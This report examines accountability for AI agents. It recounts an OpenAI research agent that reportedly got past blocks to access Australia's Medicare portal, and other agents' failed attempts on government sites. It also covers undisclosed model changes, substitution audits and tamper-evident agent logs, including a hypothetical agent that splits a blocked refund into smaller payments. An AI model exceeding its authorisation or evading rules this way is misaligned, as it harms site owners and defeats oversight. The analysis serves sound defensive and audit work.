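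Accounts of the files written to the server differ. Albanese said that the agent had written data to a government database. OpenAI's email mentioned only "a small test file", which the agent had created and then read back. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, suggested a more innocent explanation, that since at least 2018 the portal itself had been saving a temporary image every time a visitor asked for a chart. He wrote this on 25 September, before ministers released the email. OpenAI had no obvious reason to invent a test file, so chart images are unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they could account for some of the files the government found.

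It is not settled whether this was a hack. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) called it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that repeatedly refused its requests. But archived copies of the portal examined by Alexander Martin suggest that the site may have been open to visitors without a login. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told him it was "still unclear" whether this was a hack in the normal sense. However, OpenAI's later statements about credentials and written files describe more than reading an open web page, and OpenAI says it had not authorised what the agent did.

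The agent's activity logs could probably settle all three points, but neither OpenAI nor the government had released them when Alexander Martin wrote. The public therefore has to rely on OpenAI's description of its own records, and that description seems to have changed once already.

### Could Services Australia have identified the agent?

Kwon agreed with a suggestion at the hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. If the agency's staff had noticed something odd, they would have started with the portal's logs. A web server normally records the time of each request, the network address it came from and what was requested. These records can show that a program is making the requests, but usually not whose program it is, because the address may belong to a cloud company that rents computers to thousands of customers, or to a service that fetches pages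 for other people.

Outside investigators did trace a similar case at the statistics website of UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. The evidence in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (Rowan H-J, 2026) comes mostly from other websites. Forty minutes after a burst of automated requests to the UN site, a page listing the same web addresses appeared on a small public wiki. Access logs from the wikis involved showed 54 IP addresses from Microsoft's cloud behind this page and related activity. Of these, 45 had also edited another wiki in a wave of edits that OpenAI had confirmed came from its agents. Some of the agents had also used labels like "CHATGPTTEST1", which is weak evidence on its own because anybody can type a label.

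Services Australia had only one site's logs, with no reason to compare them with a wiki's and no confirmation from OpenAI. The agent's behaviour wouldn't have identified OpenAI either. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a list of agent activity compiled by a nonprofit research lab, includes one case with "Model and operator unknown" and another in which models from several other developers tried to get past a website's restrictions. The agency's staff might have worked out that an agent had visited, but they probably could not have named OpenAI.

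Tracing is much easier for the developer. OpenAI's record of the run could show which website the agent had visited, so identifying the affected agency was simple once somebody read it. But everyone else depends on the developer to look. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, told the same hearing that it had searched for unauthorised access to Australian government systems by its own models and found none, a claim the government has no obvious way to check.

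### The attempts going back to March

Reports that outside researchers had found other attempts going back to March are based on *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, by Cable, Chiu and colleagues at Transluce (2026). The researchers studied public records from urlquery.net, a security service that scans web pages on request, and found tens of thousands of scans that agents had apparently ordered.

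The unusual data retrieval began in March, although Cable and colleagues also found weaker signs of similar activity in November 2025. On 6 March, an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried increasingly elaborate ways to get them after simpler ones failed. The three attempts to break into websites came on 25–26 May (a University of New Mexico digital library), 28 May (Data USA, a public statistics site) and 20–21 June (the AIHW). None appears to have succeeded, but Cable and colleagues could see only public scans and can't rule out successes elsewhere.

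According to Information Age, the agent failed at the AIHW and then moved on to Medicare on 19 June, but the AIHW attempt that Cable and colleagues found came at least a day later. The agent may have made several attempts, some of which left no public trace. So the scans don't confirm that the agent turned to Medicare because the AIHW had blocked it. OpenAI did not answer when the news site TechCrunch asked whether the Medicare access and Transluce's findings were connected.

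Cable and colleagues linked the Data USA and AIHW attempts to OpenAI because they shared targets, tactics and timing with an earlier group of agents. Those agents, described in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, had left about 18,000 posts on a small German wiki and identified themselves as OpenAI's, which OpenAI later confirmed. The attribution is therefore an inference from similar behaviour that relies on OpenAI's confirmation about the earlier group. It is fairly strong for those two targets, and OpenAI told Alexander Martin that much of the activity overlapped with cases it was already reviewing. Cable and colleagues did not directly link the New Mexico attempt to the same group.

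A week later, Transluce's *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more failed attempts, against the US Department of Education and Library and Archives Canada. This time the lab said it did "not confidently attribute" them to OpenAI, though the tactics were consistent with the company's agents. Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026) adds that agents sent the education site more than 200,000 requests on 17 June, looking for data that seemed to match a question in one of Google's benchmarks. Any developer could have been testing its agents on that question, so the match doesn't help much to identify whose agents they were.

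On 24 September, the day after Transluce's first report, OpenAI told the AIHW about its agents' activity. OpenAI said the activity had not met its threshold for disclosure because the data its agents obtained seemed to be public and their attempts to get past access controls had failed. It is unclear whether the report prompted the notice, since Albanese announced the Medicare breach at about the same time. OpenAI did not state its disclosure thresholds in its blog post, so an organisation that hears nothing can't tell whether OpenAI's agents left it alone or OpenAI considered their activity too minor to mention.

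The same limit applies to the incidents OpenAI has made public. By 16 October it had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Ten days earlier, Information Age had reported that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. The figures are compatible because one case can involve several organisations, but neither counts everything OpenAI's agents did.

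### An apology, a review and planned laws

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that its models had accessed government websites in ways they "were not authorised to". Kwon apologised again at the hearing on 6 October, saying "That should not have happened", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI also promised money for Australian cyber defences and a local taskforce, which it expected to finish its work by the end of the year.

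Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that OpenAI has blocked live internet access in these research environments, so agents there read stored copies of web pages. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have caught the Australian activity and alerted staff for urgent review. The block is more reassuring than the monitoring because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. An outside tester could check the monitoring claim by replaying the June run through the current system. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had also learned to notify affected organisations early, even with partial information.

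OpenAI has answered for much more than MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator has. A named executive travelled from the United States to explain the company's conduct to a parliamentary committee, which could question him and has since made a recommendation on responsibility for agents. Legal consequences are less certain. Albanese said the government would take urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the federal police, as Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. On 6 October the government was still considering whether the access had broken Australian law.

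The government's review called the timing and method of OpenAI's first notice inadequate. It recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, including those where an agent misbehaves but no one intended harm. New AI laws planned from 2027 may include this requirement, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both told the committee they would welcome a reporting requirement.

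How much this would help depends on when the deadline starts. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and the law had given it three days from then to report it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did but still 57 days after the agent got in. To shorten the 54 days before the discovery, the law would have to require developers to monitor their agents as they run, or to review the records within a set time.

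## Model names that stay the same while the system behind them changes

OpenAI's record of the Medicare visit identified one run of one experimental model. The marketplace in the refund example would probably have less information. Its payment record might show that the $900 came from an agent running on "GPT-4o" or "Claude Fable 5", but developers keep changing what they serve under names like these. Two customers who request the same model name on the same afternoon can even get different systems.

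### What decides whether the agent pays

People usually use "the model" to mean its weights, the numbers set during training. The weights are only one of the things that determined whether the refund went out. The table lists seven, each with a change that could turn a refusal into a payment while the product's name stays the same.

| Part of the system | What it does | A change that could release the $900 |
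|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Turn the text so far into probabilities for the next word | An update makes the model more agreeable, and it gives in to a persistent buyer |
| System prompt | Gives the model its standing instructions | The employee shortens the instructions and drops the $200 rule |
| Tools | Let the agent look things up and act | The order database starts writing the month before the day, and the agent takes an old purchase for a recent one |
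| Memory | Carries notes over from earlier cases | An old note wrongly records that a supervisor approved this buyer's claim |
| Safety filters | Block or redirect risky requests | The deployer loosens a filter that used to stop large payments |
| Routing | Decides which server or model handles a request | At a busy hour the complaint goes to a smaller model, which overlooks the rule |
| Sampling settings | Control how randomly the model picks among possible words | A higher setting makes rare answers more common, including "refund approved" |

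To say which system paid the refund, an investigator would need to know the state of all seven at the moment of payment. No single company is likely to have that information. The marketplace controls the instructions, the deployer may control the memory and some filters, and the developer usually controls the weights and much of the routing. (An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could, adds changes that no company made.)

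### The flattering GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness over the next year without changing the name, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An update on 24 and 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive decisions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had gone well. It did not announce the change because it expected the effect to be subtle.

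Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Anyone who used GPT-4o all week therefore had the old model, then the new one, then the new one with different instructions, and then the old one again. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

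If the refund agent had run on that version, a buyer who insisted they were owed $900 might have had more success on 26 April than on 30 April. The date of the payment would help an investigator, but OpenAI released and withdrew the version gradually, so on several of those days the date alone doesn't show which version a person was using.

### Faults in serving Claude

A developer can also change a system without meaning to. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. The first began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming feature that would let the model read much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones, reaching 16% in the worst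 hour, on 31 August.

These averages don't show how unevenly the fault affected users. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too, so a user could have received degraded responses for most of a conversation. The share of misrouted requests also varied by where customers had bought access, peaking at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and staying below 0.0004% on Google's.

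The other two faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes discarded the most probable next word. Anthropic took weeks to find the causes, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and so still did well on the company's tests. Anthropic's privacy rules are good for users, but they also made the faults harder to trace by limiting when engineers could read users' conversations.

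In spring 2026, Claude Code got worse again, and this time the changes were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists them:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, was medium instead of high.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. After that, the software discarded the model's older reasoning at every turn.
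- From 16 to 20 April, a new line in the system prompt told the model to keep final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. In later tests, one evaluation showed a 3% drop.

None of this affected customers who connected to the models directly through the API, the interface for programmers. So on 5 April, someone using Claude Opus 4.6 through Claude Code and someone using it through the API had different systems under the same model name. The bug in the reasoning history is the most worrying of the three for accountability, because the agent kept editing files while it lost the reasons for its earlier edits. A refund agent with that bug might hold a payment until a supervisor approves it, then lose track of why it was waiting.

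### Fable 5 and the models that answer for it

Anthropic designed Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, to pass some requests to another model, and advertised that it did so. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked each request. If they flagged one as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or as an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic said it would tell users every time.

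The rules have since changed. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Opus 5 now answers flagged biology requests, while Opus 4.8 still answers flagged cybersecurity requests. Anthropic's own apps notify the user of the switch and label which model answered. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, memory and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. If the marketplace sold laboratory supplies, a product sheet attached to a complaint might trigger one. API customers get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback model, so if the refund agent was built on the API, the operator would at least have chosen to allow any substitution.

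A label helps an investigator only if it appears in the record the investigator has. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports that Claude Code noted each switch in a separate log event, not in the answer, so independent testers had to search the logs to find out which model had done what. In one test of long agent tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, and the system switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. On a set of graduate-level science questions, "Claude Fable 5" scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when the testers counted refusals as wrong answers.

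Anthropic had also planned to substitute deliberately weakened answers, without telling users, when they asked Fable 5 about frontier AI development. It disclosed this in one paragraph of the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes a model's safety testing. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers protested, including some who usually side with the company, and within a day Anthropic apologised and promised to make the limits visible. In a later update, quoted by Willison, it said flagged API requests would also return a reason for the refusal.

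Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* argues that changes like this one, made while a model is answering, are easier to hide than changes to its training. A company could apply one to a single political party or a single person and withdraw it quickly. Forethought wants companies to publish "system specs", in which they would make promises about the whole deployed system as well as the model. It would be easier to hold a company to a written promise than to an unwritten expectation, but outsiders would still need a way to check that the company was keeping it.

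### Testing a model from outside

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared versions of ChatGPT's models a few months apart and found large changes in their results on the same tasks. Critics objected that the paper had measured changed behaviour, not lost ability. For instance, a model that starts putting formatting marks around its code will fail a test that runs the answer exactly as written, even if the code is as good as before. The objection is fair, but it matters less for attribution, because the agent's changed behaviour cost the seller $900 whether or not the model had become less able.

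*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a service is running the model it names. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they match. If both sets of answers come from the same model, an answer should match those in the other set about as well as it matches those in its own. The test statistic is the average match within the first set, plus the average match within the second, minus twice the average match between them. A result well above zero is evidence that the models differ. The auditor can shuffle the answers between the sets many times to see how large a gap chance alone would produce.

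In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% across several kinds of alteration, with the false alarm rate set at 5%. One of these alterations was quantisation, storing the weights as less precise numbers to save money. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models, using a stricter false alarm rate of 1%. The test flagged 11 of the services, when fewer than one would be expected by chance. One service, run by Perplexity, was about as far from Meta's original as a different model would have been.

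A badly implemented setting can change a service's answers, so the result doesn't show that 11 services were cheating. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways a provider can avoid detection. It can send only some requests to the cheaper model. When a quantised version answered 20% of requests, the same kind of test caught the substitution only about 5% of the time, no better than its false alarm rate. The provider can also recognise well-known test questions and use the real model to answer them. Asking the model for its name doesn't help much, because the provider can use a system prompt to make it give a different one. Classifiers trained to recognise each model's writing style did no better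 than chance at telling quantised models from the originals.

Research in 2026 has focused on relays, companies that resell access to other developers' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao and colleagues' test to three unofficial resellers, at the 5% significance level. The test distinguished answers that one reseller sold as GPT-5 from the official model's answers. According to the paper, passing the test does not prove that a reseller is honest, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

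Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use much simpler questions. They ask a model to pick a letter, number or colour from a list, because different models tend to pick different answers. For each audit, they ask five such questions 50 times each and compare the answers with 1,000 stored answers per question from the official model. They run a chi-squared test for each question and then combine the five results. The audit cost at most five cents and, in tests where 16 current models stood in for one another, reached the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four claimed models they studied in detail.

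The audit can also reject a relay that is serving the right model. When Miao and colleagues kept the model the same but changed the system prompt or the sampling settings, the audit often reported a mismatch. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, it did so every time under the larger changes. These are false alarms if the only question is whether the weights match, but they are useful to someone trying to find out which system paid a refund, because a different system prompt is a real difference between systems.

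Customers may also pay for more reasoning than they get. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, send a relay the same puzzle twice in random order, once at the effort level the customer pays for and once at a lower level. If the relay treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, so the paid answer would win seven times in a row only 0.8% of the time. The auditor tracks the results with an imaginary bet, staking part of a pot on the paid answer in every round. The pot can't grow on average if the relay is cheating, so a pot that keeps growing is evidence of honest service, and the auditor can stop when the evidence is strong enough.

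This method could certify 20 of the 27 models tested. On a test relay where Zhang and colleagues knew which services had been downgraded, it certified every honest service and wrongly certified 3.7% of the downgraded ones. Six of seven commercial relays failed on at least one model. Passing shows only that the relay handles the paid request better than the cheap one, so a relay that reduced the highest effort level to a medium one might still pass.

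These tests measure how a service behaves over many requests, usually at the time of the test, but the refund involved a single request in the past. If an auditor had sent 250 requests to Sonnet 4 in early August 2025, when Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, on average two would have gone to the wrong servers, far too few to stand out. Even a service that passes comfortably may therefore have handled the seller's case with a different system.

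### Rerunning the refund

The marketplace could instead give the agent the same complaint again and see whether it pays. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that it didn't pay the first time, because a language model normally picks each word at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. If the agent had a 2% chance of paying this refund, a single rerun would fail to reproduce the payment 98% of the time, and 100 reruns would all fail to reproduce it about 13% of the time. Repeated runs are still useful for estimating how often the system makes this mistake, which matters when deciding whether the operator should have noticed it.

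Turning off the random choice, so that the model always takes the most probable word, doesn't guarantee the same answer either. Cai and colleagues ran two small open models this way on commercial services and on their own computers. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

The likely cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. A machine that keeps three digits will calculate 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of the sums. The differences are tiny, but they can decide which of two almost equally probable words the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice.

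Faults in the serving software can be just as hard to reproduce. The fault that dropped the most probable word from Claude's answers appeared or disappeared depending on the batch size, what the server had computed beforehand, and even whether Anthropic's engineers had their debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could therefore work on one request and fail on the next.

The marketplace may also no longer have what it needs for a rerun. The developer may have retired the model, and even a current model can become unavailable without much warning, as Fable 5 did when Anthropic temporarily suspended access to it after launch. The original inputs can be deleted too. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of it, while OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover its agent's visit to the Medicare portal. After a delay that long, the marketplace would have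 to rely on its own logs.

### Fixing the version, the arithmetic and the weights

The simplest remedy is version pinning, where the operator requests a specific dated version of a model and the developer promises not to change it. This protects the operator from updates like the one that made GPT-4o flattering. But pinning fixes only the weights and perhaps some settings. It would not have prevented the misrouting of August 2025, and the Claude Code problems of 2026 arose without any change to the weights. Pinning also ends when the developer retires the version.

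The operator also has to trust the developer to serve the pinned version. Cai and colleagues suggest trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can produce a signed statement of which software and weights they ran. In their trial, sealing the computation reduced total output by less than 3% when the server was handling 64 requests at once. This is the most promising approach for a disputed refund, because it could in principle tie a particular answer to a particular model without any statistics. The operator would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and somebody would have to publish a reliable fingerprint of the genuine weights to compare with the signed statement. Most importantly, the provider has to agree to offer it, and a relay that profits from substituting models has no reason to do so.

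Engineers can also make the arithmetic repeatable. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times through an open model with random choice turned off, and got 80 different answers. After its engineers rewrote the operations that depended on batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, though the model ran more slowly. Random choice can stay on if the operator saves the starting number the computer uses to generate its random choices. A rerun on different equipment may still differ, since Cai and colleagues saw a model's probabilities shift between two types of Nvidia chip. An exact rerun of the $900 payment would confirm what the agent did but not explain why. To look for the reason, the marketplace could then change one input at a time, such as the buyer's tone, and see which change stops the payment.

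None of this is possible without the weights. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. That keeps a later investigation possible, but the weights are only one part of the system, listed in the first row of the table. To rebuild Fable 5 as it was on a particular day in June 2026, Anthropic would also need that day's classifiers, routing rules and system prompts, and it can retune the classifiers at any time. The seller would still need Anthropic's permission to run the preserved model.

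## The Auditable Agents framework: what a record must contain

If the marketplace can't rerun the system that paid the $900, it has to rely on what it recorded at the time. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues work out what such a record needs from what an auditor should be able to state after an audit: which action is in question, its context, whether it complied with a given rule, who was responsible, and how far anyone can trust the evidence. Each of these five statements requires the record to meet a condition.

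| What the auditor must state | Condition | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Action recoverability | Share of relevant actions in the log; average share of necessary fields kept for each one |
| Its context | Lifecycle coverage | Share of a run's phases that the log shows; amount of activity in the phases it misses |
| Whether it complied | Policy checkability | Share of rules that the log can settle |
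| Who was responsible | Responsibility attribution | Share of actions with a full delegation chain; average length of chain recovered |
| How far to trust the evidence | Evidence integrity | Protection against tampering, from level 0 to level 3 |

A record must include the context of an action, such as earlier attempts that were blocked. Suppose the agent had tried to pay $900, a check had blocked it, and the agent had then sent five payments of $180. Each payment is under the $200 limit, so a log of successful payments shows nothing wrong. The auditor needs the blocked attempt to see that the agent got round the rule. According to Nian and colleagues, existing tools rarely record retries, approvals and handoffs as separate phases.

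Responsibility in this framework means the delegation chain, not legal liability. Even a complete chain doesn't show that the approver thought about the decision. For example, a log of Cigna's batch denials could have named a physician for each denial.

A system counts as auditable if it meets the minimum its operator sets for each main measure. "Auditable Agents" gives no guidance on where to set these minimums, so two operators with identical logs could reach opposite conclusions. It also doesn't prove that its five conditions are enough. It argues that each can fail while the other four hold, and that obvious candidates for a sixth, such as timeliness, fall under one of the five.

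### Ten refunds, eight log entries

Suppose the refund agent makes ten refunds over $200 in one day, and a supervisor approves all ten. The marketplace treats these payments as the relevant actions. To reconstruct a payment, the marketplace needs the time, amount, recipient and order number. The delegation chain for each refund consists of the agent, the supervisor who approved it, and the marketplace.

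The log contains only eight of the refunds. Two of the eight entries have no order number. Three, including the entry for the $900 refund, have no approver. The measures come out as follows:

- **Actions recorded:** 8 of 10, or 80%.
- **Fields kept:** six entries have all four fields and two have three of the four, so the average is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0.75) ÷ 8, or about 94%.
- **Full delegation chains:** 5 of 10, or 50%. The average length recovered is 1.8 links out of 3, because five refunds have all three links, three have only the agent, and two have none.

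The 94% excludes the two missing refunds. If the marketplace deleted the two entries without order numbers, the share of fields kept would rise to 100%, while the share of actions recorded would fall to 60%. An auditor therefore has to read the two figures together.

The log also doesn't show that two refunds are missing. Calculating the 80% requires knowing that there were ten refunds. A researcher running a test knows that number, but an auditor in a real dispute needs a second record, perhaps the payment company's statement.

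For the five refunds with a named approver, the auditor can check that the approval came before the payment. For the other three, the auditor can't tell whether nobody gave approval or it just wasn't recorded. So the marketplace can't show that the $900 refund followed the approval rule, even though it did.

Suppose the log has no approver field. Nian and colleagues prove that if checking a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the record cannot show whether the rule was followed, because combining the entries cannot supply the missing field. The marketplace could log all ten refunds with all four fields, score 100% on the first two measures, and still be unable to tell whether anyone had approved any of the payments. If the log could show whether its three other rules were followed, it would score 75% on policy checkability, because this measure counts every rule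 equally, however important it is.

The paper says this is not a deep result, and it follows almost directly from what "required" means. The proposition also covers only the extreme case, so it no longer applies once one entry names an approver, even if every other refund remains unsettled.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) extends the framework to claims about many actions, such as "a supervisor approved every refund over $200". One proven exception contradicts the claim. To support it, the auditor needs evidence that the record includes every refund and that each one complied. Without either, the claim is undecidable, as it is for the marketplace, whose record has two missing refunds and three blanks.

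Zhao also warns against relying on approvals that the agent records itself. In an invented case, an agent's chat window logs a user's confirmation of an email, but the server that issues permissions has no approval covering that recipient and attachment. If the server's log is complete, the email broke the firm's rule. For the same reason, a refund approval should name the amount and the buyer. Otherwise the agent could pay $900 after a supervisor approved $90.

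A useful entry can be short. The system in *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) checks each tool call before it runs and stores the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version, and an identifier that matches the request to its record. The version matters because the marketplace may later raise its limit from $200 to $1,000, and an auditor would then need to know which limit applied when the call was made.

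### Showing that nobody changed the log

A log with every field filled in is of little use to the seller if the marketplace could have edited it after the complaint. Engineers call a log tamper-evident if it is built so that later changes can be detected. Nian and colleagues grade logs on four levels:

- **Level 0, none:** anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a sign.
- **Level 1, append-only:** users can add entries but can't delete or reorder them. No cryptography protects the individual entries.
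- **Level 2, hash-chained:** each entry depends mathematically on the one before it.
- **Level 3, signed:** entries also carry digital signatures, which an outsider can check without relying on the original system.

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a piece of data. Changing a single character gives a completely different fingerprint. In a hash chain, each fingerprint also covers the previous one:

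fingerprint of entry 4 = hash(entry 4 + fingerprint of entry 3)

If someone changes the third refund from $900 to $90, the fingerprint of entry 3 changes and no longer matches entry 4, so the check fails.

But a marketplace that controls the whole log could recalculate every later fingerprint too. Signatures stop an intruder who lacks the secret signing key from doing this, but not a marketplace that holds the key itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly points out that outsiders still have to trust the operator if the operator runs the append-only log. One solution is to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, so that a rewritten log would no longer match the outsider's copy. Even a level 3 log therefore protects the seller from the marketplace only if someone else holds the key or a copy of the fingerprints.

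A hash chain also can't reveal a refund that never entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident recorder for agents, excludes completeness from its goals. Zhao treats completeness separately, as something an auditor has to check by comparing the log with a record that the agent doesn't write.

Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that the underlying problem is logs written by the party whose activity they record. Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt for it. The payment company would then hold ten signed receipts to compare with the marketplace's eight entries. Scott Shambaugh had a similar, though unsigned, record of MJ Rathbun's activity, kept by GitHub rather than by the agent's operator.

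### Before, during and after the payment

What an auditor can learn also depends on when someone collects the evidence. Before the agent runs, an engineer can inspect its code and settings and notice that the payment tool has no approval step. This shows that the agent could make a payment without approval, but not whether it later did.

Software placed between an agent and its tools can check and record each action while the agent runs. It misses any action that bypasses it, and it usually identifies the agent that made a call more reliably than the people and other agents behind that call.

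Afterwards, an investigator can combine records from several companies but can't restore a field that nobody stored. Protecting a log late doesn't verify its earlier history either. If MJ Rathbun's operator had signed SOUL.md on the day it was released, the signature would have proved nothing about the previous six days.

Nian and colleagues support their case with three tools, one for each of these times. Members of the same research group built all three, and the paper doesn't combine them in a complete audit of a working system.

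#### 617 security findings

*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the pre-deployment tool, a scanner that reads an agent's code and settings without running the agent. Among other things, it checks whether text from a user or a model can reach a dangerous operation, such as a command that runs code. In six open-source agent projects, the scanner produced 617 security findings and rated 269 of them critical. Of all the findings, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

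The number of real flaws is probably lower, since only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. In a separate scan of OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, a later version of the tool produced 680 raw findings and marked 615 as likely false positives, most of which reflected OpenClaw's deliberate decision to trust its plug-ins. That rate may not apply to the six projects, but a raw count can be very misleading.

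On a benchmark that Zhang, Nian and Zhao built themselves, the scanner found 40 of 42 known vulnerabilities and raised six false alarms. *AgentLens* (2026), a paper from outside the group, reports that the scanner identified no validated vulnerabilities in Langflow, a tool for building agents. *AgentLens* also notes that a flaw found in code may be impossible to trigger in a real run.

The larger problem is that the 617 findings are security flaws, which are a weak proxy for poor auditability. Nian and colleagues reasonably argue that an insecure system is unlikely to produce trustworthy evidence, but an agent that falls for a malicious message might still log every payment correctly, and a very secure agent might log nothing. The replay test described earlier is more direct evidence because it examined existing agent logs, which rarely included approvals. Two of the six projects are also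 a benchmark and a simulation of human behaviour, so they provide little evidence about commercial agents that handle money.

#### A delay of 8.3 milliseconds

The runtime tool described in *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) intercepts an agent's actions before they take effect. It extracts the text from each tool call, compares it with 22 patterns associated with attacks and leaks, and applies the operator's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human. It blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set and wrongly flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls.

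Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and for 99% of calls it was no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A language model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so nobody would notice the delay. The researchers ran the test locally and don't list signing among the steps they timed, so the figure is best read as the time it takes to check an action.

Other groups' results also suggest that writing records and checking rules take little computing time. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 0.73 microseconds for writing a hash-chained record, and Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports less than a millisecond for checking typical rules. For refunds over $200, waiting for the supervisor takes longer. Yuan and colleagues suspend the agent for up to five minutes while a person decides.

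The sample code in "Auditable Agents" also shows how an important field can be left unprotected. The fingerprint covers the tool call, the time, the previous fingerprint, and identifiers for the agent and the record, but it has no separate entry for the decision or the approver. Unless the tool-call data includes them, someone could change the approver's name without breaking the chain.

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (2026) builds on the framework and argues that a system should issue a certificate for each action when it makes the decision, so that an auditor has less to reconstruct later. That would suit the refund case, provided the certificate includes the approval.

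#### Working out who wrote what

The third tool is for when the logs are gone. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, consider a text that several agents wrote together, with no labels showing who wrote which part. Their method requires each agent to have a secret key before it starts writing. The key slightly changes the probability of each word as the agent writes. An auditor who holds all the keys can later score every token (a word or part of a word) against each key.

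A single token is very weak evidence of authorship, so the auditor averages the scores over a window of 64 tokens. The agent with the highest average is the likely author of that stretch. To find where one author stops and another starts, the auditor looks for a sustained change in the gap between the best and second-best scores.

In tests with four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent, compared with 17% to 25% for random guessing. Two general-purpose language models, given only the text, got 19% to 32%. But a statistical method that compared the text with a profile of each agent, without using keys, got 73% to 77%. The keys therefore improved on the best keyless method by 5 to 12 percentage points.

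*Auditable Agents* also reports a much lower range, 21.5% to 24.5%, for a different task. The researchers took logs of failed team projects, replaced every agent's name with a generic label, and asked a language model which agent had made the decisive mistake. Without the keys, the model was right 0% to 4% of the time.

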